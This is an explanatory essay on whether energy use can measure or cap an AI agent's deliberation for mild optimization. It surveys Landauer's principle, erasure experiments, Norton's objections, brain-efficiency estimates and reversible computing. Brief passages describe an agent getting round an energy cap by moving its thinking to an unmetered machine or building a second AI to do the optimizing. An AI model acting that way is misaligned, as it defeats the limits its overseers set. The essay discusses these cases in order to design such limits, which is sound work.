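# Energy and thermodynamic cost as a measure of an agent's computation

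## Why one might measure thinking in joules

When a processor adds two numbers, it changes the state of physical components, and in every computer now in ordinary use that change turns electricity into heat. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed how much heat computation has to produce in lectures in 1948, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025), a review of the physics that followed. AI safety researchers have since taken an interest in the same quantity because they would like to build AI systems that do not search too hard for extreme solutions. To limit how much a system searches, they need something they can measure, and energy is one candidate. Whether it is a good one depends on whether the energy an agent uses tracks how much it computes, and on whether limiting its energy would limit its computation.

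Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use "agent" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) to mean a system that pursues a set of goals through a series of actions. Deliberation is the computation an agent performs to choose what to do, not to carry out the choice. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, instead of searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Arbital's online reference entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops, whereas a maximizer might fill galaxies with pink cars. It might do this even if its score stops rising at the first pink car, because it can never be completely certain that a car is pink. It ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with a 0.999 probability, and it can always try to raise the probability further.

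Letting the agent accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success would allow it to choose a modest plan but wouldn't require it to. Arbital objects that the galaxy-filling plan passes this test as easily as the modest one. The threshold also doesn't limit how much the agent searches for a plan, which is a reason to measure the search itself.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, and training does not instil the written objective exactly either. The gap may do little harm under light optimization, but they argue that under strong optimization the system is liable to end up working against what its developers meant, and that nobody can tell in advance where this shift will occur. Such a limit has to apply to some quantity, but Taylor and colleagues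 had already noted that it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization".

### Counting steps, tokens and joules

Programmers have rough ways of measuring deliberation. Game designers limit how many moves ahead a chess program looks so that people can enjoy playing against it. For language models, the usual unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up a median 94.7% of the cost of running the model in such runs.

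Such counts depend on what one decides to count. Some models do part of their reasoning "latently", by updating an internal array of numbers instead of writing words, and researchers have compared these models by their number of latent updates. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) gives an example where this comparison misleads. On a school-level maths problem, a model made only one latent update, but then wrote 28 tokens of text containing three steps of calculation and the answer. With two marker tokens, the total came to 31. Even a complete count of tokens would be a poor way to compare different models, because a token from a large model takes far more arithmetic than a token from a small one. Counts of arithmetic operations also vary with the processor, because some processors multiply in a single instruction and others run a loop of additions.

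Energy seems to avoid these problems because it is physical, an ordinary meter can measure it, and it does not depend on how anyone divides the computation into steps. A meter on the processor would have registered both the latent update and the 28 tokens. That is presumably why joules turn up in informal proposals for milder AI. A comment in the online discussion *Laziness in AI* suggests minimizing the computation that goes into planning, which it says could be measured in joules. Megan Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, includes energy use among the general measures that would penalize thinking. But "energy use" can refer to several physically different quantities.

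### Energy, heat and entropy

The joule is the unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so a 1-watt bulb uses one joule each second (NIST, *Kelvin*). A laptop that draws 50 watts uses 3,000 joules in a minute. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 1.7 × 10^18 joules, according to an International Energy Agency estimate quoted in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026).

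The total amount of energy never changes, but its form does, and some forms are more useful than others. *The power of being explicit* (Ouldridge, Brittain and ten Wolde, 2018) compares a raised weight with a hot gas. The weight's energy depends on a single quantity, its height, which an experimenter can control, for example by lowering the weight on a rope to turn a wheel. The gas's energy is spread over the motions of its many particles, which no one can control individually. Work is energy transferred through motion that we can control, and heat is energy transferred through motion that we can't. One traditional form of the second law of thermodynamics is that no process can convert heat into work as its sole result. So a computer that "uses" a joule has turned a joule of useful energy into heat that can do no more work at the temperature of its surroundings.

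Temperature sets the scale of random motion. BIPM's *SI unit* page, from the international bureau of weights and measures, defines the kelvin by fixing the Boltzmann constant k at exactly 1.380649 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Multiplying k by the temperature T gives the thermal energy kT, which is roughly the energy a single moving part has from random motion. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. This is a natural unit for computing, because a signal much weaker than kT would be lost in the noise. The physicist Rolf Landauer noted in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that although the signal must have this much energy, the machine does not necessarily have to lose it.

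Entropy measures how uncertain the state of a system is, and the bit is a convenient unit for it in computing. If the possible states have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all of them. A binary digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy. A digit that is 1 nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a digit whose value is certain has none. Physicists use the same formula in other units, in which one bit equals k ln 2 joules per kelvin. When Q joules of heat flow into surroundings at temperature T, the entropy of the surroundings rises by Q/T. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never decreases, so a machine can reduce the entropy of its memory only if its surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses.

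### Energy drawn, held and dissipated

An electricity meter measures the energy a device draws from the supply, but the device may store some of that energy, as a battery does. The energy a computer holds limits how fast it can compute, though in principle the computation need not use any of it up. Lloyd shows in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that quantum mechanics allows a system with average energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter, with its whole mass counted as energy, could therefore perform up to about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

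Dissipated energy is energy turned irrecoverably into heat, but some of the heat that leaves a machine is recoverable. Condon and colleagues use the example of a particle in a cylinder with a piston. If one pushes the piston in slowly, the work passes into the surroundings as heat, and letting the piston out slowly recovers all of it. If one pushes it in quickly, some of the work is permanently lost, however slowly one lets the piston out afterwards. Entropy production, the total rise in entropy of the machine and its surroundings, measures this loss. With energy counted in units of kT ln 2, entropy production equals the heat released minus the drop in the machine's entropy, and by the second law it is never negative.

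A meter at the wall measures the total energy a machine uses, including energy that goes into neither deliberating nor carrying out the result. Landauer distinguished memory devices that can hold a bit without dissipating energy, such as magnetic cores, from electronic flip-flops, which dissipate energy for as long as they hold one. A machine built from flip-flops therefore adds to the meter reading even when it is computing nothing.

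### Logically reversible and irreversible steps

Whether physics sets a minimum energy for a step depends on what the step does to information. Landauer called a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely define its inputs. NOT is logically reversible because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output. AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. It is irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The simplest irreversible step is bit erasure, which sets a bit to a fixed value whatever it was before.

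Entropy measures how much information a gate loses. Two random binary digits entering an AND gate have two bits of entropy between them. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. A gate that keeps only the output therefore loses about 1.19 bits, and that entropy must move elsewhere, normally into the surroundings as heat. Erasing one random digit removes exactly one bit, and the least heat this can release, the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. A NOT gate loses no information, so it has no such minimum.

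An operation can be logically reversible without being thermodynamically reversible, and vice versa. NOT is logically reversible, but an ordinary chip dissipates energy when it performs it. For the opposite case, suppose the cylinder serves as a memory, with a particle in the top half standing for 1 and a particle in the bottom half for 0. Slowly pushing the piston to confine the particle to the bottom half erases the bit's old value, which is logically irreversible, yet all the work remains recoverable. Condon and colleagues therefore treat logical and thermodynamic reversibility as independent properties. Many physicists use the words more loosely. Lloyd, for example, writes that AND and erasure require "dissipation", though on the stricter usage they require only a release of heat.

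### Three questions about the cost of a computation

People who argue about energy and thinking tend to conflate three questions. What is the least energy a computation could require on any physically possible machine? How much energy does it use on a given machine? What would an agent do if someone charged it for the energy?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that modern computers use about a billion times the Landauer limit. This gap matters to anyone who hopes to restrain an AI by rationing its energy. Suppose an operator cuts an agent off after a million joules. The agent can write a million tokens on a machine that uses one joule per token, and a billion on a machine a thousand times more efficient. How much the cap restricts deliberation therefore depends on how much computation the machine does per joule, which engineers keep increasing. Physics would limit that increase only if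 the computation requires some minimum energy. If each elementary step of thought needed one erasure at the Landauer limit, a million joules would still allow about 3.5 × 10^26 steps at room temperature, and if thought needs no erasures, the Landauer limit doesn't restrict the number of steps.

How an agent would respond to a charge on joules is a question more for decision theory than for physics. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a standard framing in which the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of deliberating. If that cost rises, some computations are no longer worth performing. However, the charge may not fall on deliberation alone. Kinniment thinks it would be hard in practice to separate computation spent on deciding from computation spent on execution, so a general charge would also steer the agent towards plans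 that take little energy to carry out. The agent might also move its thinking to an unmetered machine. Arbital insists that an agent must not count as mild if it builds a second AI to do the hard optimizing, however little effort the building took. Anyone using energy as the measure therefore has to set an accounting boundary that specifies which machines and which joules count as the agent's.

Writers who start from the same physics reach different views of how energy bears on computation. Landauer held that it sets a hard limit, because useful computers cannot avoid logically irreversible steps and each such step releases heat. Charles Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, accepts that these steps release heat but denies that this limits computation as such, because a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation in reversible steps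 if it keeps a copy of its input. For Condon and colleagues, the energy a computation uses depends on the machine, including how its gates connect and how well they suit the inputs they receive. Ouldridge and colleagues link energy to information, holding that recording the state of one physical system in another requires energy. Kinniment is interested in penalties that a designer would impose to make an AI deliberate less.

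## Energy as a hard limit: Landauer's principle

Landauer's principle is that a machine must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each random bit it discards. Landauer also argued that a useful computer has to discard information all the time. If both claims are right, energy is a hard limit on computation, and anyone who controls an agent's electricity can limit how much it computes, however good its software is.

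### What physicists assumed before 1961

Physicists in the 1950s already thought that computation had to use a minimum amount of energy, but they were wrong about which operations required it. Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that people in casual discussions took it for granted that each logic step must dissipate about kT. Two accepted results seemed to support this. Sending a bit down a communications line was supposed to take kT ln 2, and any measurement was supposed to take energy too. The physicist Léon Brillouin had argued that seeing a molecule takes a photon with more than kT of energy, because a weaker one would be lost in the background radiation, and he assumed that the photon's energy was then dissipated. Landauer thought it very odd that people accepted this argument. Even if one method of measuring uses that much energy, another might use less.

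The written record from this period is thin. The statement usually attributed to von Neumann comes from a book that Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death. According to the statement, the energy required is kT ln 2 "per elementary decision of a two-way alternative" and for each unit of information transmitted. Brillouin's 1956 book has a chapter on computing, but it never discusses logical operations such as AND. Landauer thought von Neumann could have found the right answer and perhaps did, but nobody had published evidence that he had.

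Landauer's 1961 paper tied the minimum energy a computation requires to the information it discards. Previously, every step was thought to require energy, so an energy budget would directly limit the number of steps. On Landauer's account, the budget limits only how much information a machine can discard, and a further argument is needed to show that this limits how much it can compute.

### Why resetting a bit takes friction

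Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. Suppose the task is to put the particle in the right valley. If an operator knows it is on the left, he can push it over the hill and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side. If he knows it is already on the right, he can leave it alone. Neither case uses any net energy, but the operator has used two different routines, and a computer normally applies the same routine whatever the data.

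Without friction, one fixed sequence of pushes could not bring the particle to the right-hand valley from either starting point. Frictionless motion can run backwards, and the reversed motion would start with the particle at rest in the right-hand valley and end sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The laws of mechanics don't allow one starting point to have two outcomes under the same forces. The reset therefore needs friction, which turns energy into heat. Landauer thought this heat was useful because a computer has to wipe out small differences in the histories of its signals, which would otherwise build up from one cycle to the next.

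He then argued that the computers of 1961 could not avoid such steps, and neither could any machine with the same logical organization. A designer could not get around this by picking reversible gates from the usual one-input and two-input functions. A reversible machine only shuffles its possible states among themselves, so after each cycle every bit must still be 1 in exactly half of them. AND fails this test because it returns 1 for only a quarter of its inputs. Copying a bit's old value, NOT, exclusive OR (which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1) and the negation of exclusive OR all pass, but no combination of them produces AND.

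Landauer knew that a device with three bits could get round this. It leaves two bits, p and q, unchanged and flips a third bit, r, when p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up holding p AND q, and the device can recover its earlier state. But every AND then needs a new bit set to 0, and the old inputs stay in memory, so a long program would fill the machine with leftovers. Setting the new bits to 0 beforehand also requires erasure. Landauer concluded that a fully reversible machine would not be a useful computer. He later accepted that this was a mistake, after Bennett found a way to clear the leftovers without erasing them.

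### Compressing one particle to half its volume

The minimum can be derived from the one-particle cylinder, which has its piston at the top. The walls are at temperature T, and a thin partition across the middle keeps the particle in the top half (1) or the bottom half (0). To reset the bit to 0 without checking its value, the operator slides out the partition, which lets the particle move through the whole volume V, and then slowly pushes the piston down to the middle.

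The pressure of an ideal gas of N particles in a volume v is NkT/v, so one particle exerts an average pressure of kT/v. Reducing the volume by a small amount dv therefore takes work of (kT/v) dv. Adding up these amounts from V down to V/2 gives

W = kT ln(V ÷ V/2) = kT ln 2.

The particle keeps exchanging energy with the walls, so its average energy is the same at the end as at the start. All the work must therefore have left through the walls as heat. This heat equals the Landauer limit, 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. The operator can then put the partition back and raise the piston through the empty upper half without doing any work, which leaves the memory holding a 0 and ready for use.

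The answer doesn't depend on the size of the cylinder or the mass of the particle. No mechanism can lower it, because the second law requires the surroundings to gain at least the k ln 2 of entropy that the bit loses.

The operator can recover the work by letting the piston back out, but that makes the bit random again. Blank memory is like a charged battery in this respect. An agent can start with a supply of it, but once that runs out, the agent has to use energy to make more or find a way to clear its memory without erasing it.

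### Other operations and unequal odds

The same reasoning covers operations other than erasing one bit. Condon and colleagues state that a machine that turns n equally likely states into m equally likely states must release at least kT ln(n/m) of heat. Clearing a byte turns 256 states into one, so it releases at least kT ln 256 of heat, eight times the minimum for one bit.

If the states are not equally likely, one has to calculate the minimum heat from the drop in entropy instead. Landauer's example is a computer with three bits, p, q and r. In each cycle it replaces both p and q with the old value of r, and replaces r with the old value of p AND q. Eight equally likely states become four, two with probability 3/8 each and two with probability 1/8 each. The entropy falls from 3 bits to about 1.81, a loss of 1.19 bits, the same as for an AND gate that keeps only its output. The minimum heat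 is 1.19 × kT ln 2, or 0.82 kT. Landauer's paper gives 1.18 kT, which appears to be the loss in bits without the factor of ln 2.

A bit that is 0 nine times in ten has 0.47 bits of entropy, so erasing it can take as little as 0.47 times the usual limit, or about 0.32 kT. To achieve this with the cylinder, the operator first lets the partition slide slowly upwards until the bottom compartment takes up 90% of the volume. Nine times out of ten the particle is below the partition and pushes it up, which yields work. One time in ten the particle is above it, and the operator has to do work to compress it. On average he gains 0.37 kT. He then removes the partition and pushes the piston to the middle as before, which takes 0.69 kT, so the net work he does is 0.32 kT.

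The operator can save this much only because he knew the odds and built them into the procedure. If he removes the partition while it is still in the middle, he uses the full 0.69 kT, however lopsided the data are. If every bit is already known to be 0, the right procedure is to do nothing, which uses no energy.

### How many erasures a joule pays for

Erasing a random bit at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so a machine at that temperature can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 random bits per joule, whatever software it runs and whatever it is made of. A 50-watt laptop running for a minute could erase at most about 10^24 bits. The electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025 would be enough to erase at most about 6 × 10^38 bits.

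Turning this into a cap on deliberation requires an assumption about how the agent thinks. Suppose it searches through possible plans and must erase 1,000 random bits of scratch work after each one. It can then consider at most 3.5 × 10^17 plans per joule. If it leaves only ten such bits per plan, the limit is a hundred times higher. Better software can therefore raise the number of plans per joule, but not the maximum number of random bits erased per joule.

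The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer lowers it, but this saves energy overall only if the agent has somewhere cold to release its heat. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that works at -269 °C and needs an estimated five times the minimum energy. The minimum at that temperature is about 4 × 10^-23 joules, so the device would use less than a tenth of the room-temperature limit. But in a warm room, a refrigerator has to carry the heat away. Even a perfect refrigerator that removes kT_chip ln 2 of heat from the chip delivers kT_room ln 2 to the room, so the minimum total energy is the same as if the chip had been at room temperature.

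Erasing a bit can take less than kT ln 2 of work if the memory is asymmetric. Chattopadhyay and colleagues review an experiment that showed this with a bead in a trap whose two wells had different shapes. If the final state gives the bead more room than the initial state did, part of the lost entropy reappears inside the memory. Wolpert (2018), in *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation*, shows that this doesn't help if the computer will be reused, because the internal entropies then don't affect the minimum work, which depends only on the logical operation.

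That result strongly supports a hard cap, because the minimum depends on the computation and not on the machine. But the minimum doesn't rise with the difficulty of the answer. Wolpert also worked out the least work that a general-purpose computer needs to produce a given string of bits. It is kT ln 2 times the sum of three terms: the length of the shortest program that produces the string, the logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen program produces it, and the logarithm of the probability that a random program halts at all. The work is needed to erase the record of which of the many suitable programs ran. By a theorem of the mathematician Leonid Levin, a string that needs a long program is also correspondingly improbable, so the first two terms cancel, leaving at most a constant that depends only on the machine, however intricate the string is.

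### Measuring the heat from one bit

The amounts of heat are so small that nobody tested the principle directly for half a century. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in detail the first direct test, which the three reported with colleagues in 2012. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam that switched rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart created two wells, and the bead sat in one or the other. With the laser at high power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to jump across by chance.

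To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They repeated each procedure a few hundred times and calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. Slower pushes released less heat. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimated that an infinitely slow push would release 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.693 kT.

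This average covers only the runs in which the bead ended in the right place. In the slowest series, with a push of 40 seconds, about 80% of runs succeeded. The heat averaged 0.59 kT over the successful runs and 0.26 kT over all of them. Both figures are below kT ln 2, but erasing a bit with 80% reliability has a lower minimum, about 0.19 kT, because the final state is still partly random. Some single runs released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, when the random motion of the water happened to carry the bead the right way. The limit applies to the average, so an agent could by luck release less heat than the limit on a few erasures, but not on average over 10^20 of them.

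Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem of failed erasures. Every 10 milliseconds they photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as a chosen pair of wells would have done. They could therefore use a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental jumps. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work when they extrapolated to very slow cycles. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle could end up in either one. That took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, which ties the work of erasure to the loss of a possible state rather than to the handling of the particle.

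Neither team counted the energy its equipment used. Jun and colleagues lit their particle with a 5-milliwatt laser. In the roughly 15 seconds the particle takes to drift from one well to the other, the laser emits more than 10^19 times the energy they attributed to the erasure, so measuring the laboratory's total energy use would not have revealed Landauer's limit.

Magnetic memory is closer to what computers use. Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, made an array of magnets less than 100 nanometres wide. They used one magnetic field to remove the barrier between the two directions of magnetization and another to drive the magnets into the state for 1. They reflected a laser from about 10,000 magnets at once to measure how the magnetization lagged behind the fields, and from this they calculated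 the energy lost per magnet. In runs between 300 and 400 kelvin, the loss was 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10^-21 joules. In five trials at room temperature, it was 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10^-21 joules, about twice Landauer's limit. The team describes its result as within two standard deviations of the limit, which is true of the first figure but not quite of the second. They attribute most of the excess to imperfectly aligned magnets.

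Recent quantum experiments test broader versions of the principle. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) separated two linked clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms and tracked them for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the atoms as the system and the rest as its surroundings. The changes in entropy, energy and correlation between the two parts agreed with the predictions of quantum theory. The experiment did not erase a bit, so it supports the general relation between entropy and energy behind the principle, but not the specific minimum of kT ln 2 per erased bit.

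*Thermodynamic Recycling of Algorithmic Failure Branches* (2026) describes a newer experiment, run on an IBM quantum processor, that did erase information and released less heat than the Landauer limit. The experiment used an algorithm that sometimes fails and leaves its quantum bits in a useless state. The researchers fed these leftover bits into an error-correction circuit, which has to keep erasing its records of which errors occurred, and this reduced the heat from the erasures. The result doesn't break the second law, because the usual limit assumes surroundings in equilibrium. The leftover bits were not in equilibrium, which made them a resource, like a partly charged battery. A cap on heat alone would not count such a resource, so the operator has to include it within the accounting boundary.

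### Is the limit proved?

These experiments show that certain ways of erasing a bit dissipate about kT ln 2 of energy when done slowly. A hard limit requires that no other way would dissipate less, which the experiments cannot show. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued since *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005) that nobody has proved this.

Norton's main objection concerns the entropy of a random bit. If a thousand of the cylinders have their partitions in place, half holding a 1 and half a 0, the standard proofs give each cylinder an extra k ln 2 of entropy because its bit is random. Norton replies that each particle is confined to one half of its cylinder. Not knowing which half doesn't give the particle more room to move, so it doesn't add any entropy of the kind that heat and work depend on. On Norton's account, the entropy appears when the operator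 slides out the partition and the particle spreads into the whole cylinder without doing work. The usual erasure procedure dissipates energy because it starts with this step, and Norton sees no proof that every possible procedure must include such a step.

James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Tony Short and Berry Groisman answered in 2007 with a proof that doesn't rely on the entropy of a random bit. Suppose a device could reset a bit using less than kT ln 2 of work. One could record which half of a cylinder a particle is in, use the record to let the particle push a piston outwards, and collect kT ln 2 of work from the heat of the surroundings. The device would then clear the record using less work than was collected. The only net change would be that heat had turned into work, which would violate the second law, so no such device can exist. The same engine is behind the puzzle of Maxwell's demon.

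Norton responded in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) that the steps this proof allows are inconsistent with each other. He argued that one could combine them differently to erase a bit without dissipating heat, violating the second law. Ladyman and Katie Robertson replied in 2013 that the steps cannot be combined in that way.

Norton also has an objection that would raise the limit. Proofs in this field assume that a machine can carry out a step slowly enough to waste no energy. But at the scale of single molecules, thermal motion makes a perfectly balanced process as likely to drift backwards as forwards. Norton calculates that for a step to be r times as likely to end up finished as back at its start, the total entropy of the machine and its surroundings must rise by at least k ln r. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times k ln 2. This minimum applies to every step, whether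 or not it discards information, which would bring back something like the view of the 1950s. At those odds, one joule at 300 kelvin would be enough for at most about 8 × 10^19 steps.

In the control experiment by Jun and colleagues, moving the particle without erasing anything took almost no energy, but they didn't count the energy used by the camera, the computer and the electrodes, which kept the process moving in the right direction. Norton would expect to find the missing entropy there, so the result does not necessarily refute his argument.

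Most physicists accept the principle, but philosophers have not reached agreement. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes it as a rigorous consequence of statistical physics, with the experiments as extra reassurance. The argument from the second law seems strong enough to support a cap on erasures. A reusable memory that beat the limit on average, in ordinary surroundings at a single temperature, would make possible a machine that runs on the heat of the air, and nobody has come close to building such a machine. If Norton is right about jiggling, the cap is tighter. The weak part of the case is the assumption that thinking requires erasures.

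### From joules to brains

An agent with a steady power supply is limited in how fast it can erase bits, as well as in how many it can erase. Wolpert derives a general relation between the useful energy that reaches an organism or robot and the most computation it can perform per unit of time. Joseph Carlsmith applied the same idea to people, calling it the "limit method", in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

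The brain uses about 20 watts and runs at about 310 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. It can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each basic arithmetic operation in an equivalent computer corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, then 7 × 10^21 operations per second would be enough to match it. Carlsmith used this figure only as an upper bound. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software.

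The bound is so high because the brain seems to use far more energy than the minimum. Carlsmith used estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second arriving at the brain's synapses, the junctions between its nerve cells. If 20 watts were divided evenly among them, each signal would use 7 million to 700 million times the Landauer limit. A different agent with the same 20 watts might therefore be able to think far more than a person does.

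Jacob Cannell disputes this in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the brain is already close to the practical limit for any conventional computer that does the same work. A signal at a synapse does something like a multiplication, which would take many elementary steps in a digital machine, and each step needs far more than kT ln 2 to be fast and reliable. Much of the energy also goes into moving signals along the brain's wiring. Cannell estimates the minimum for this by treating a wire as a chain of tiny devices, each subject to a minimum energy like Landauer's.

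Two replies appeared on the same forum in 2023. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics doesn't require the energy use that Cannell treats as fundamental. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, criticized the model of wiring. The electrons in a metal wire move together rather than hopping from one device to the next, so he thinks the model matches the losses in real chips only by coincidence.

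The experiments address part of this dispute. Jun and colleagues protected their bit with a barrier of 13 kT, which made accidental jumps very rare, yet erased it using 0.71 kT. So erasing a reliable memory doesn't have to turn the barrier's full energy into heat. But their cycles took seconds, whereas nerve cells signal in milliseconds, and faster erasure takes more energy. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out Cannell's figures for a machine as fast as the brain. The dispute matters greatly to anyone who wants to restrain an agent by rationing its power. Twenty watts would limit a conventional machine to roughly as much thinking as a human brain does if Cannell is right, but might allow thousands or even millions of times more if his critics are right.

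## Computing without a minimum cost: reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to information that a machine discards, so it would not restrict an agent that discarded none. In 1961 Landauer believed that no useful computer could work this way, because leftover data from earlier steps would fill its memory. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) showed that a machine can clear this data without discarding information, by running the computation backwards. Since this works for any program, thermodynamics sets no minimum energy per step of computation, and an energy cap alone puts no fixed limit on how much an agent can deliberate.

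### Clearing scratch work by running backwards

A reversible machine needs gates that lose no information. Computer scientists now call Landauer's three-bit device the Toffoli gate, after Tommaso Toffoli, who pioneered reversible circuits with Edward Fredkin. The gate flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1, so using it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, the gate sets it to the AND of the first two, and if the second bit is also fixed at 1, the gate copies the first bit into the third. If the first two bits are both fixed at 1, the gate performs NOT on the third. AND and NOT are enough to build any logic circuit, so Toffoli gates are too, given a supply of bits with known values.

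Suppose an agent will carry out a plan only if the plan passes three tests, and the bits a, b and c record the results. An ordinary machine would combine them with two AND gates. A reversible machine uses two scratch bits, s and t, and an output bit, all starting at 0. The table shows the case where all three results are 1.

| Step | What the gate does | s | t | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
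| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | flips s if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | flips t if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy | flips the output if t is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute | flips t if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute | flips s if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both scratch bits return to 0 for all eight possible inputs, although the machine never resets them. Resetting s without using a and b would release at least 0.81 kT ln 2 of heat for random inputs, because s is 1 a quarter of the time. The last two steps avoid this because a, b and c are still in memory and determine the values of s and t. The machine has to copy the answer before these two steps, which run the computation backward and would otherwise remove the answer too.

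Bennett proved the general result for Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. He added a second tape, on which the machine records the rule it applies at each step, and a third for the answer. The machine computes while writing this history, stops recording while it copies the answer, and then retraces its steps, blanking each record as it goes. If the ordinary machine takes n steps and writes an answer l squares long, the reversible one takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps and needs n + 1 squares for the history. The factor of four comes from splitting each step into two simpler ones and performing both forwards and backwards. A million-step computation with a 100-square answer therefore takes 4,000,405 steps on the reversible machine.

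At the end, the memory contains the answer and the original input. The input usually has to stay, because many inputs may lead to the same answer. Bennett showed that four further stages can clear the input too if the answer determines the input and the machine has a program that computes the input from the answer. But Condon and colleagues point out that no efficient method of this kind exists for one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. An agent that evaluates many of these functions has to store the old inputs or erase them.

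### The price in memory and time

A history as long as the computation is a serious drawback. A machine that runs for a trillion steps in a million squares of working memory would need a trillion squares for its history. Bennett's first remedy was to divide the computation into segments. After each segment, the machine saves a copy of its working memory, retraces the segment to blank the history tape, and reuses the tape for the next segment. With a thousand segments, the history takes up a billion squares and the saved copies another billion, about 1/500 of the extra memory needed before. To clear the saved copies as well, the machine reverses the whole procedure at the end, so in total it performs every original step twice forwards and twice backwards.

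In 1989 Bennett applied the same trick repeatedly to the saved copies, or checkpoints. The machine can make or clear a checkpoint only while it holds the one before, because it has to run the segment between them. To complete two segments and keep only the final checkpoint, it runs the first segment, runs the second, then undoes the first. That takes three segment runs and room for two checkpoints. For four segments, it treats each pair as a unit and follows the same pattern, which takes nine runs and room for three checkpoints. Each doubling of the number of segments triples the runs and adds one checkpoint. Ten doublings give 1,024 segments, which need room for 11 checkpoints and 3^10 = 59,049 runs, about 58 times as many as an ordinary computer needs.

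A machine with more memory can make fewer runs. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* shows that if the job is divided into k parts at each level instead of two, k^n segments take (2k − 1)^n runs and n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For 1,024 segments this gives the following options.

| Parts at each level | Checkpoints | Segment runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 59,049 |
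| 4 | 16 | 16,807 |
| 32 | 63 | 3,969 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,047 |

A reversible machine can replace any ordinary machine that takes T steps and uses S squares of memory. Its running time grows only slightly faster than T, and its memory grows as S log(T/S). The extra growth in running time can be made as small as one likes, but reducing it increases the constant factor in memory.

Halving uses the fewest possible checkpoints, but it makes more runs than necessary because Bennett's schedule leaves one checkpoint unused while the machine works towards the midpoint. *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains* (Yokoyama, 2026) proved that with the minimum number of checkpoints, the best schedule for n segments takes about n^1.33 runs, compared with n^1.58 for halving. For the example of 1,024 segments and 11 checkpoints, the recursion behind this result gives 27,231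 runs, fewer than half of Bennett's 59,049.

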